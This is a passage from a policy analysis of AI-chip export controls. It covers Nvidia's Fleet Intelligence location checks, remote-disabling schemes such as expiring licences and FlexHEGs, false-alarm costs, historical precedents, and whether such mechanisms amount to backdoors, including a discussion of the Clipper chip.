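A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not where the chip is. The software estimates location from the time delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs. An Nvidia official told Free Malaysia Today in December 2025 that this would give a sense of location on a par with other internet services. A strict distance limit depends on whether the timed message is also the signed one, which isn't clear from Nvidia's descriptions. The dashboard also sorts machines into "compute zones", but Nvidia's *Inventory* guide explains that these labels come from the customer's own agent. An auditor should therefore treat a compute zone as the operator's claim and rely on the timing for evidence of location.

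Nvidia's *Usage* guide explains how customers can stop the agent or unenrol a machine, which then sends no data until they enrol it again. This is to be expected of a maintenance tool, and it supports Nvidia's position that owners remain in control. But the software works for enforcement only if somebody notices when a machine stops reporting and is prepared to act.

Nvidia has since made the tool compulsory for some buyers. The company had reportedly begun to require cloud providers in South-East Asia to join a monitoring programme as a condition of official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States, so they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS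 audits. It said it would also continue its own checks at customer sites.

When the tool was optional, a machine that did not report was simply one whose owner had not signed up. The change matters because once a neocloud has agreed to report, a machine that does not is a reason to ask questions. How much suspicion is justified depends on details that Nvidia left out. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no start date, no list of chip models and no consequence for operators that decline. At least some sellers seem willing to take part. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his firm would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its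 customers get approval.

The rule would have covered Megaspeed. It would not obviously cover a distributor or shell company that buys servers and never runs them, which is the usual smuggling route. It also would not apply to a company inside the United States, such as Aivres, that resells servers. Nvidia has chosen neoclouds, the customers that are easiest to reach because they need a continuing relationship with their supplier and run their machines all day.

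Coverage is still small. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's. The monitored GPUs equal about 1% of those roughly 10 million Nvidia chips, and Nvidia has shipped more since.

| Group of chips | Approximate number |
| --- | --- |
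| AI chips shipped by the five largest designers by late 2025 | 20 million |
| Nvidia's share of those | 10 million |
| Advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024–2025, by one estimate | more than 450,000 |
| GPUs that Fleet Intelligence monitors, November 2026 | more than 100,000 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Nvidia, because many of the 10 million chips are in American data centres, where smuggling is not a concern. The share of chips covered in places such as Malaysia and Singapore matters more, but Nvidia has not disclosed it. Most of the 100,000 also presumably belong to operators who volunteered because they wanted the maintenance data. Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, gave Nvidia feedback on an early version. Operators like these are the least likely to divert chips, so the first 1% probably adds less to enforcement than the next 1% would.

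### Offline chips, stolen keys and borders

A chip can respond to a location check only when it is switched on and connected. Servers in transit or storage are offline for ordinary reasons, as were the boxed servers that Megaspeed would not let Nvidia inspect. A verification rule therefore needs a deadline for buyers to install and enrol the chips, and a way to record repairs and retirements.

Many missed location checks will be false alarms. Suppose 100,000 chips must pass a check every week, smugglers have taken 500 of them, and 1% of the rest miss the check because of repairs, power cuts or network faults. Investigators then have about 1,500 chips to trace, two-thirds of which are exactly where they should be. Smuggling is easier to pick out when servers are moved in bulk, as they usually are, because 500 missed checks from one buyer in the same fortnight look different from a thousand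 scattered failures. The shipments alleged in the Supermicro case involved some 10,000 chips in about three weeks. They would have been hard to miss if the chips had already been enrolled, but the servers allegedly left before any operator had installed them. A deadline for enrolment would still have raised the alarm, though weeks or months later.

The check also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key, after which a valid signature would no longer prove that the chip had answered. This is a serious concern in export control because the suspected smuggler has the chip. Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its hardware fingerprint instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100% of the GPUs in small-scale tests, but a working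 system would have to tell millions apart. The other remedy is better physical protection for the key, which has to be built into new chips before they are sold.

Location verification has a limit near borders that better software cannot entirely remove. CSET puts the accuracy of pings at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News, so pings cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. They can easily distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across a narrow strait. Northern Vietnam is harder still because it borders China. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the border, so a landmark there can exclude China only if the signal's round trip takes less than about 0.9 ms. Any uncertainty about how long the chip took to sign makes that harder to establish. In such places, an inspector may have to confirm where the chip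 is.

Chips already sold are the largest gap in location verification for now. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can send health data to Fleet Intelligence but does not support its attestation check. An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the company was examining options for older generations, but the version released in May 2026 still left them out. The H100 trial suggests that some form of location check is possible on these chips. But owners would have to install an update, and those who have diverted their chips have a strong reason not to. Location verification can make future smuggling riskier, but it will recover few of the chips already smuggled.

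Location checks also don't show who is renting a chip remotely or what they are using it for, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats checks on the user and on the use as separate tasks. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running regional cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Only the cloud operator's customer records could distinguish the two cases. The article also concludes that tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit deep inside layered infrastructure. The trials are evidence against that conclusion, since a chip can answer a challenge however many companies stand between it and the vendor.

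## What it means to disable a chip remotely and who could hold that power

A smuggled chip keeps working after it fails a location check. The seller can refuse further orders and prosecutors can pursue the intermediary, but American officials cannot seize the chip from a data centre in Shenzhen. Remote disabling would stop or slow the chip, and could do so where inspectors have no access, but it would also let someone other than the owner halt the owner's machine.

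### Stop commands and expiring licences

The simplest way to disable a chip remotely is a stop command. An authority sends a signed message over the network, and the chip shuts down once its firmware has checked the signature. If the network fails, the message never arrives and the chip keeps running. This protects an honest operator who loses the connection, but a smuggler can cut it on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that the only reliable off-switch is a licence that lapses unless someone renews it, because the owner controls what information reaches the device. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejects stop commands for the same reason.

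With a licence, the authority stops the chip by doing nothing. Petrie's design is the one with thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip. It works as follows:

1. Each block generates a long random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs that number with a private key and returns the result, which is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits, then adds a set amount to its "usage allowance".
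4. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls, such as an addition circuit or a switch that routes data.

The main version of the design keeps no secret on the chip, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds nothing they could use to forge a licence. An old licence can't be reused, because each licence matches only one random number.

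If the network fails, a licensed chip keeps running until it uses up its allowance. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to restore contact, and emergency routes such as satellite links or carrying the data by hand. Carrying it by hand is practical because there is little data. If each chip has 1,000 blocks and each random number takes 16 bytes, the requests from 10,000 chips total 160 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

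A power cut is worse than a network failure because the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on. If a storm took out both power and network, a data centre's accelerators would still be idle when the electricity came back. The reset does make smuggling harder. A server has to be unplugged to be moved, so chips smuggled into China would arrive with no allowance.

Smuggled chips could still request new licences. The requests travel through the owner, so a smuggler could forward them from Shenzhen through the original buyer's account in Malaysia. Petrie doesn't specify how the authoriser decides whom to license. To enforce export controls, the authoriser would have to combine the licence with a location check or an inspection, and the licence would be only as reliable as that evidence.

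An expired licence need not stop the chip completely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes licences that the chip can check offline, and when a licence expires, the chip would be either throttled or shut off. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. An H100 would then perform about 10 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its operator could probably keep the machine on and look for the fault, but could not do much paid work with it.

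### Location limits and performance caps

Under a location limit, a chip exchanges messages with a trusted landmark and enters a restricted mode if it cannot show that it is in an allowed place. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that governments require a similar limit in all new AI chips, which would have to attest their location securely "in order to function".

The ambiguity of slow replies is much more serious when a chip enforces a location limit. If a landmark only gathers evidence, an investigator can wait for a better reading. Under a location limit, a long network failure restricts the chip just as smuggling would, after whatever grace period the designers allow. Whoever runs the landmarks could also disable a particular chip by ignoring its messages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips could send anonymous messages and accept landmarks run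 by several states, but acknowledges that an operator could refuse to answer anonymous messages.

A cap limits a chip's performance or the number of chips that can work together. A chip whose cap is fixed at manufacture needs no permission to run and works the same way during a network failure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside link would carry a model's written answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange in training. A smuggler with 10,000 such chips would have 78 separate groups instead of one large cluster.

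Those groups could still run trained models, so a cap on linking chips would only reduce the value of smuggled ones. Ansari considers limits built into the chip speculative and cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. As those methods improve, the cap will restrict training less.

| Form | What stops or limits the chip | What happens if the network fails |
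| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop command | A signed message | The chip keeps running |
| Expiring licence | No renewal | The chip runs until its allowance is gone, then stops or slows |
| Location limit | No timely reply from a landmark | The chip stops or slows after any grace period |
| Fixed cap | The chip's own design | The chip runs as before, within the cap |

Licences and location limits are harder for a smuggler to evade than a stop command because a chip that stays out of contact eventually stops working. For the same reason, they can disable a lawful owner's chip during a long outage. A longer licence makes this less likely but also lets an owner who has lost authorisation keep using the chip for longer. No setting avoids this trade-off, because the chip cannot distinguish an accidental outage from a deliberate disconnection.

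### Who could hold the authority

Giving this power to **the vendor alone** would require the fewest new institutions, because vendors already control their chips' firmware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that chips with a feature called secure boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. They think it may be possible to write firmware for existing accelerators that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Nvidia's statement that its chips contain no kill switches can still be true, because such firmware may never have been written. But because of secure boot, nobody could easily add the function without the vendor's help.

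A vendor with this power would also have commercial reasons to use it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware controls could benefit chip companies by helping them enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who link cheap gaming cards together for AI training. But a buyer might reasonably worry that a pricing dispute could end in a shutdown.

A government agency could be the only holder of the signing key. The vendor would build the disabling mechanism but could not operate it, so it would have no say in which customers' chips were disabled. But each foreign data centre would depend on the agency's continued approval, and US policy has changed often, as the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule showed. An owner who bought chips lawfully under one policy could not be sure that their licence would be renewed under the next. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disabling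 political, because many states would refuse to give anyone so much leverage over them. He places the technology at the research stage and calls its political prospects "speculative".

The vendor could keep the keys and disable chips only when a government official ordered it to. Separating the decision from the means of carrying it out would let the vendor challenge a doubtful order before obeying it. How much this protects the chip's owner depends on whether the vendor has a right to refuse and enough time to use it. Customers would probably still blame the vendor for a shutdown, and someone would have to settle who pays for a wrongful one.

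An **owner** might want to be able to lock its own chips if they are stolen. This wouldn't stop an owner who is smuggling the chips, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a stronger version called a binding commitment, in which the owner accepts a rule for a fixed period, cannot revoke it during that time, and can prove to others that it is in force. For example, a cloud company in Malaysia might commit its chips to a location limit for a year in return for a quicker export licence. The company would still suffer if the location check malfunctioned, but it would have chosen that risk and could decline to renew the commitment.

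Dividing the authority to disable a chip among several parties can make a shutdown harder or easier, depending on what they have to agree to. If five parties must all sign a stop command, any one of them can prevent a shutdown, but if all five must sign each licence renewal, any one can cause a shutdown by refusing or by being offline.

Suppose each of five signatories is unreachable 1% of the time, independently of the others. A renewal that needs all five signatures fails about 4.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵). If any three are enough, it fails about once in 100,000 attempts. If any one is enough, it almost never fails, but a single friendly or corrupt signatory could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* considers all of these arrangements. Something like three out of five seems the most sensible for export control, since no single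 hostile or careless party could decide the outcome.

Dividing the key also protects against theft. Petrie warns that a thief with the private key could issue unlimited licences, and that an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie's remedies include requiring several parties to use the key together, keeping backups in different places and using different keys for different batches of chips. Ansari says nobody has built a comparable system for multi-party control over AI training runs, a related idea. Its designers would still have to decide what happens when a signatory does not respond.

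### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most developed proposals for shared authority are the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) that Petrie, Aarne and others set out in 2025. They designed FlexHEGs for agreements between states that don't trust each other, which is a harder problem than stopping smugglers.

A FlexHEG has two main parts. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can see the data and instructions going in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys, and it can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The designers keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

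The guarantee processor can produce signed statements about the chip, such as its approximate location or how much computation went into a model, and leave people to act on them. It can instead enforce rules by blocking operations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that the statements-only version gives states no coercive power they did not already have. A buyer could therefore accept a FlexHEG without accepting remote disabling, as long as nobody could later switch on enforcement without the buyer's consent.

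That condition is hard to guarantee because the rules are meant to change. The processor accepts an update only if the right parties have signed it, and in one version it blocks the chip unless the owner installs an update every three months or so. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could also change the rules for approving later updates. Whoever controlled the updates could therefore expand their own powers, so who belongs to that group matters more than the initial rules.

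The proposals limit this power with a baseline ruleset, a set of uses that remain available even when a licence has lapsed. It might allow small clusters, or approved tasks such as running a particular model with its safeguards in place. A hospital using an approved model could then keep running it through a dispute or an outage. But nobody can reliably force owners to update the baseline, so a loophole in it could last as long as the chip. Someone with a smuggled chip could also use it for anything the baseline allows. That might not matter much in a treaty about dangerous training runs, but it is a problem for export controls, which aim to keep the chip out of China altogether.

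FlexHEGs are not close to general use. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy places both FlexHEG verification and hardware off-switches at the research stage, meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. However, the blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* reports that FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. According to the same post, the technology is not ready to deploy and no FlexHEG projects are active.

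Estimates of the remaining time differ because they describe different products. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. For FlexHEG hardware built into new accelerators, Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work. Changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If Nvidia began in December 2026, the process would finish between 2030 and 2034. An integrated version can no longer meet the proposal's target of large-scale deployment by 2027.

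Firmware would be quicker, but it relies on whatever protection the chip already has. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone briefly disturbs the voltage just as the chip checks a signature, causing it to accept unauthorised firmware. Smugglers could try this because they would physically have the chips. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a publicly backed research programme to develop better hardware.

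### What a false alarm costs

Even perfectly secure hardware would act on imperfect evidence. Suppose 1,000,000 chips are subject to a location check and smugglers have diverted 10,000 of them. The check catches 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| | Number of chips | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diverted | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Where they should be | 990,000 | 4,950 |
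| Total | 1,000,000 | 13,950 |

About 35% of the flags are wrong (4,950 out of 13,950), even though the check correctly clears 99.5% of lawful chips. There are so many lawful chips that even a small error rate produces thousands of mistakes.

Nearly two in three flagged chips really are missing. That is a good result if a flag leads to an inspection, and far better than picking sites at random. At the other sites, the inspector finds the chip, notes the network fault and leaves, and the owner loses some staff time.

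If a flag shuts the chip down, the same check disables 4,950 lawfully used chips, worth about $170 million at $34,000 each. The shutdowns can also idle chips that were not flagged, because the chips in a large training run work in step. In a lawful cluster of 2,000 chips, the check would wrongly stop ten on average, and the whole job would probably halt until the operator replaced them or restarted without them.

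If the check runs weekly and the errors are independent, a lawful chip's chance of at least one false flag rises to 23% over a year (1 − 0.995⁵²). The share of flags that are wrong also grows as smuggling falls. If diversion fell to 1,000 chips, the check would produce 900 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, so 85% of flags would be wrong. To keep that share below 1% in the original example, the check could misidentify only about one lawful chip in 11,000.

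An inspection is a much better second check before a shutdown than a repeat of the first test, because it doesn't depend on the same network. If errors were independent, requiring two failed tests would shut down only about 25 lawful chips, along with 8,100 diverted ones. But a cut cable is often still cut the next day, and a faulty landmark could flag every chip in a region at once. An official who saw all the chips in Johor fail together would suspect the landmark, whereas an automatic system would already have turned them off.

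Shutting chips down automatically would stop 9,000 diverted chips at once, including those in places no inspector can enter. An authority could keep most of this advantage by refusing to renew a licence only after an inspector had found the chips missing or the owner had refused a visit. Smugglers would gain some extra days or weeks of use, which seems a small drawback compared with shutting down thousands of lawful chips.

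### Mining cards, tractors and chip-making machines

Vendors have limited or disabled their products before. None of these cases involved export controls on AI chips, but they give some idea of how such controls would work in practice.

In February 2021 Nvidia announced that a new gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Miners were buying up gaming cards, and Nvidia wanted them to buy a separate mining product instead. Nvidia made this decision alone and later extended the limit to newly made versions of other cards.

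Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining capped performance and needed no network connection, but it soon failed. In March 2021 Nvidia released a developer driver that removed the limit in some configurations, and told The Verge that it had included the code by mistake. Hackers who stole company data in early 2022 demanded that Nvidia remove the limit entirely. That May, four months before Ethereum ended mining, the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored full speed on most of the affected cards. Owners had a strong incentive to defeat the limit, as smugglers would with AI chips. A hardware lock might have lasted longer, but it would not have prevented Nvidia's mistake with the driver.

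The effect on Nvidia's reputation is harder to judge. Nvidia disclosed the limit before selling the cards and did not slow down older ones, so buyers knew what they were getting. A severe shortage of graphics cards also left unhappy customers with few alternatives.

The John Deere case involved actual remote disabling. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it went to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away. A contact familiar with the case told CNN that the thieves could not turn on the harvesters because someone had locked them remotely. The contact added that the thieves seemed to be looking for a way around the lock, and that even if they didn't find one, the machines would be worth money as spare parts.

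This case is the best precedent for stopping equipment that police cannot recover, although it rests largely on one person's account. The lock protected the dealer who owned the machines, whereas a lock used to enforce export controls would usually work against the person who had bought the smuggled chips. The case still alarmed some people who had no sympathy for the thieves, including the technology writer Cory Doctorow, who argued that a company able to stop a looter's tractor could stop any farmer's tractor, as could a hacker or government that gained control of the system.

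ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML and its customer TSMC could disable the machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could do this remotely, according to the report. Nobody has publicly tested this ability in an emergency, so the case is weak evidence that it would work reliably. The machines also need frequent servicing, so ASML could eventually put many of them out of action by withholding parts and engineers.

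According to Bloomberg's report, ASML, its government and its customer TSMC all wanted to keep the machines from an invader. The owner of a smuggled AI chip, by contrast, would want it to keep working. TSMC has continued to buy from ASML since the report, so the possibility of remote disabling need not end a commercial relationship. But TSMC cannot get these machines from anyone else, so its decision is weak evidence of what a data-centre company would do if it could choose a chip without such a control.

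## Whether an enforcement mechanism is a backdoor

A remote off-switch can make a buyer less safe even if the buyer tolerates it, as TSMC apparently does with ASML's machines. Nvidia's security objection rests on this risk. The company's main statement of the objection is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post. Its author, David Reber Jr., was Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). He wrote it after Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over the security of its H20 chip (Fortune, 2025).

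Reber's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any built-in means of controlling a chip remotely is a vulnerability.
2. Attackers will find it and use it.
3. The same chips run in so many places that one flaw would endanger infrastructure worldwide.
4. Therefore no such control should exist.

His argument is against controls that "can remotely disable GPUs without user knowledge and consent". He does not discuss location checks for export control, though he comes close in a remark about "find my phone". Four months later, when Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence, it added "hardware tracking technology" to the list of things its GPUs do not have. Opponents of the Chip Security Act also use the argument against location checks, so each premise needs testing against both remote disabling and location checks.

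### How far the argument holds

Any remote control over a chip gives attackers a target, but it can still be worth having. Nvidia's chips already have a powerful one in secure boot, which allows them to run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A thief with the signing key could write firmware that ruined any chip on which an owner installed it. Nvidia accepts this risk because the same key lets it send out fixes and keeps other people's malicious firmware off the chip.

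Reber draws a comparison with Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that governments and industry hurried to fix. Nobody had wanted those flaws, so fixing them took only work and some loss of speed. Removing an enforcement mechanism would also mean giving up the enforcement it was built to provide.

Designers should assume that attackers will find a way in. Researchers have published weaknesses in many kinds of secure hardware, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, including states, among the field's open challenges. The harm depends on what the attacker gains. A smuggler who forges a reply to a location check defeats the check but does not directly harm lawful owners. Someone who compromises a stop function can halt those owners' work. If an attacker idled 100,000 accelerators for a week, and each would have rented for $2 an hour, the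 lost rent alone would be about $34 million.

Reber lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars, casino machines and game consoles among the products that contain Nvidia GPUs, to show that one flaw could cause damage worldwide. Much of that list is irrelevant, because export controls on AI chips apply to the most powerful processors, which a game console, for example, does not need. The danger to data centres is more realistic. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* points out that vendors sell the same advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, so a flaw in the mechanism could expose military and government systems. It adds that the flaw could remain in old chips for years, when security teams already struggle to manage products that vendors no longer support.

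How far a flaw would spread depends on the design. If only exported machines run the location software, a bug in it doesn't affect an American laboratory's machines. If every chip had a stop circuit controlled by the same key, the laboratory would be at risk too. Reber's phrase "single points of failure" describes the stop circuit well but a location service poorly, because chips keep working when the service breaks down.

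Even if all of Reber's premises were true, he would still need to show that nothing such a control achieves could justify its risk before concluding that no such control should exist. He comes closest when he says that governments "have many tools" to protect nations and consumers. They do, but the main alternatives so far have been paperwork and site visits, and prosecutors say that the Supermicro defendants fooled inspectors with thousands of dummy servers. Reber makes a good case against a universal stop function, but his argument supports designing a location check carefully rather than banning it.

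### Three marks of a backdoor

Much of the dispute is about whether to call these mechanisms backdoors. A backdoor is a means of accessing or controlling a device. It differs from ordinary administration in that it is hidden from the owner, who has not authorised it and cannot remove it.

A backdoor doesn't have to be secret, though secrecy makes it worse. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, defines a backdoor as "hidden, undocumented system access". But the same page says the Clipper chip of the 1990s had a government backdoor, which the government had announced publicly. It matters more whether the chip's owner authorised the control and can remove it, since an owner gains little from knowing about a control that it never accepted and cannot switch off.

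| Mechanism | Hidden? | Unauthorised by the owner? | Impossible to remove? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed firmware update | No, but its contents may be | No, if the owner chooses to install it | The update can be declined, the signature check cannot |
| Fleet Intelligence | No | No | No |
| Mandatory location reply | No | Partly, if it is a condition of purchase | Only if it is in the firmware |
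| Lapsing licence | No | Depends on whether the owner chose it | Yes |
| Government stop command | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

A signed update is not in itself a backdoor, because the owner decides whether to install it, but it could carry one. An owner who cannot read the firmware has to trust the vendor about what it contains.

Fleet Intelligence has none of the three marks. The customer installs the agent and can read its source code and remove it. Nvidia also lets customers write a sample of the output to their own machine to see what the agent collects. Making the tool compulsory for some neoclouds makes their consent less voluntary, but they still know about the agent and can uninstall it.

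A mandatory location reply is harder to classify. A company that accepts the check in return for an export licence has authorised it, even if reluctantly, but someone who buys the server second-hand may never have agreed to it. If the function is in the firmware, neither can remove it. However, a reply that contains only a signature doesn't give anyone access to the owner's data or control over the chip. "Compulsory reporting" therefore describes it better than "backdoor", though an owner can still reasonably object to it.

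A licence that can lapse is a form of control over the chip. A cloud company that chooses a one-year licence has authorised that control, as a business does when it rents software by subscription. But if a government imposes the licence on every exported chip, the owner can neither refuse nor remove it, and the licence is effectively a backdoor, though not a secret one.

The government stop command comes closest to what Reber describes. A clause in the sales contract would make the command less of a surprise, but it matters only when the owner wants the machine to keep running. If officials could also use it under a secret order, it would have all three features of a backdoor.

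### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical evidence is the Clipper chip, which he says "represented everything wrong with built-in backdoors". Matt Blaze found the chip's best-known flaw while working at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), his later account, describes the episode more precisely than most people who now cite it.

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted ordinary telephone calls. US officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a chip that would encrypt calls but let the government decrypt them. The government persuaded AT&T to use the chip by promising to buy a large number of the devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. The government announced the chip, Clipper, in April 1993.

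Clipper relied on key escrow, an arrangement in which the government holds copies of keys that can unlock users' messages. A wiretap would have worked like this:

1. Two telephones agree on a new key for the call, the session key, and their Clipper chips use it to encrypt the conversation.
2. The chips also send a 128-bit block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It holds the sending chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with a key unique to that chip (80 bits), and a checksum, a short number that reveals errors or tampering (16 bits). The chip encrypts the whole block with a key that all compatible chips share.
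3. Investigators record the call, open the block with the shared key and read the serial number.
4. They give the number to two escrow agencies, each of which holds one share of that chip's unique key. The two shares together produce the key, which unlocks the session key, which unlocks the call.

Neither agency could listen to a call alone. The proposals to divide a stop key among several signatories rest on the same idea.

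To make users send the block, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid one. But the receiving chip did not have the other chip's unique key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key inside was real. It could test only the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Blaze experimented with a related encryption card that the NSA had given him. He found that a user could try false blocks until one passed, which took about 65,536 attempts. The user then had strong encryption that the escrow agencies' keys could not open.

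The Clipper flaw let users escape government access, but it did not let strangers listen to other people's calls. Opponents of the Chip Security Act tend to blur this distinction. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy writes that the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", and Reber writes that it could let malicious parties "tamper with the software". NIST said in June 1994 that Clipper still met its basic design objective of providing secure calls that police could tap with lawful authority. That was true for users who didn't exploit the flaw, but criminals had the most reason to exploit it.

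Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better checksum. The escrow agencies would have had to protect a growing database of keys, an obvious target for eavesdroppers. Buyers also had to trust an encryption method that the NSA had designed in secret. And Clipper needed a special chip, while ordinary software could increasingly encrypt messages at almost no extra cost. Only AT&T ever made a full product with it. Clipper was defunct by 1996, and by the end of the decade the government had given up on its successors too.

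The comparison with AI chips holds in some ways. American companies needed an arms-export licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and the government offered to let them export Clipper products freely. Offering a quicker licence for chips with location checks is a similar deal. The enforcement also has a similar weakness, since the person holding the device is the one who wants to defeat it. A smuggler who forged location replies would be doing roughly what Blaze showed Clipper users could do.

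But Clipper was designed to make private calls decryptable, and anyone who stole both shares of the escrowed keys could have decrypted them. A location reply decrypts nothing, and a thief who stole a location register would learn roughly where some chips are. Clipper also competed with nearly free software, whereas no software can replace an accelerator. The need for enforcement differs too, because police found other ways to get evidence after Clipper failed. According to figures Blaze cites, they encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never stopped them. Chip smuggling, by contrast, is already a multibillion-dollar trade, if the estimates are even roughly right.

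The Chip Security Act would be compulsory for the chips it covers, a difference from key escrow that favours the bill's opponents. NIST stressed that key escrow was available to private companies "on a strictly voluntary basis", and most declined it. If customers could refuse a bad design, it would fail in the market, but a legal mandate could keep it in use for years.

Remote disabling resembles Clipper much more closely than location checks do. An outsider would hold a key that overrides the owner's wishes, and anyone who stole that key would get the same power. The thief could stop work, whereas a stolen Clipper key would expose secrets, but Reber's warning about centralised vulnerabilities applies to both.

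### Phones, cars and who controls the switch

Advocates of chip controls have cited smartphone features such as "find my phone" and "remote wipe" as models. Reber rejects the comparison because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". He likens a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake of a car you bought, in case the dealer decides you shouldn't be driving.

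He is right that control matters more than the technology. A phone's owner turns on tracking to find the phone if it is stolen, and so wants it to keep working. The owner of an export-controlled chip may be a smuggler, who will turn off a location check before shipping the chip if he can do so secretly. Governments therefore want a mechanism that is harder for owners to disable.

The car comparison helps Reber less than it seems to. Some American car lenders install devices that can stop a borrower's car from starting after missed payments. Borrowers agree to them, often because they can't get a loan otherwise, and consumer advocates have criticised the practice for years. Buyers do sometimes accept a remote switch, then, but their acceptance may mean little when they have no good alternative. A data-centre company that needs an export licence could be in much the same position.

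Reber's contrast between an optional feature and a hardwired switch also leaves out a third option, which is compulsory software that the customer sees, runs and can turn off. Nvidia has now chosen this option. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence to prove where their GPUs are. A missing report can prompt a visit or a refused order, so enforcement doesn't require a switch that the customer can't reach.

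The word "user" is also a problem for rented servers, where the user is the cloud tenant and the owner is the operator. A tenant has no say over the operator's monitoring software, just as an employee usually can't remove the management software on a company phone. People don't call that software a backdoor, because the company owns the phone. The tenant still has a legitimate interest in knowing what the operator's tools collect, and operators could disclose this in their rental contracts.

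### What the bill's supporters answer

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say they agree with Nvidia about backdoors and kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that software for ping-based location verification could not reveal which models a chip is training or what data it is processing, and could not slow or stop the chip, even if someone moved it to another country.

This is a good answer for the kind of location check they describe, which reveals little even about location. The group puts its accuracy at about 50 miles, and a circle with that radius covers about 7,850 square miles, roughly the size of Slovenia. The power and temperature readings that operators already collect reveal more about the owner's work.

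The group also cites the bill's text, which says it may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group calls this a prohibition, but the clause only says that the bill doesn't require such mechanisms. Vendors could still add a kill switch, and Congress could still require one in a later law.

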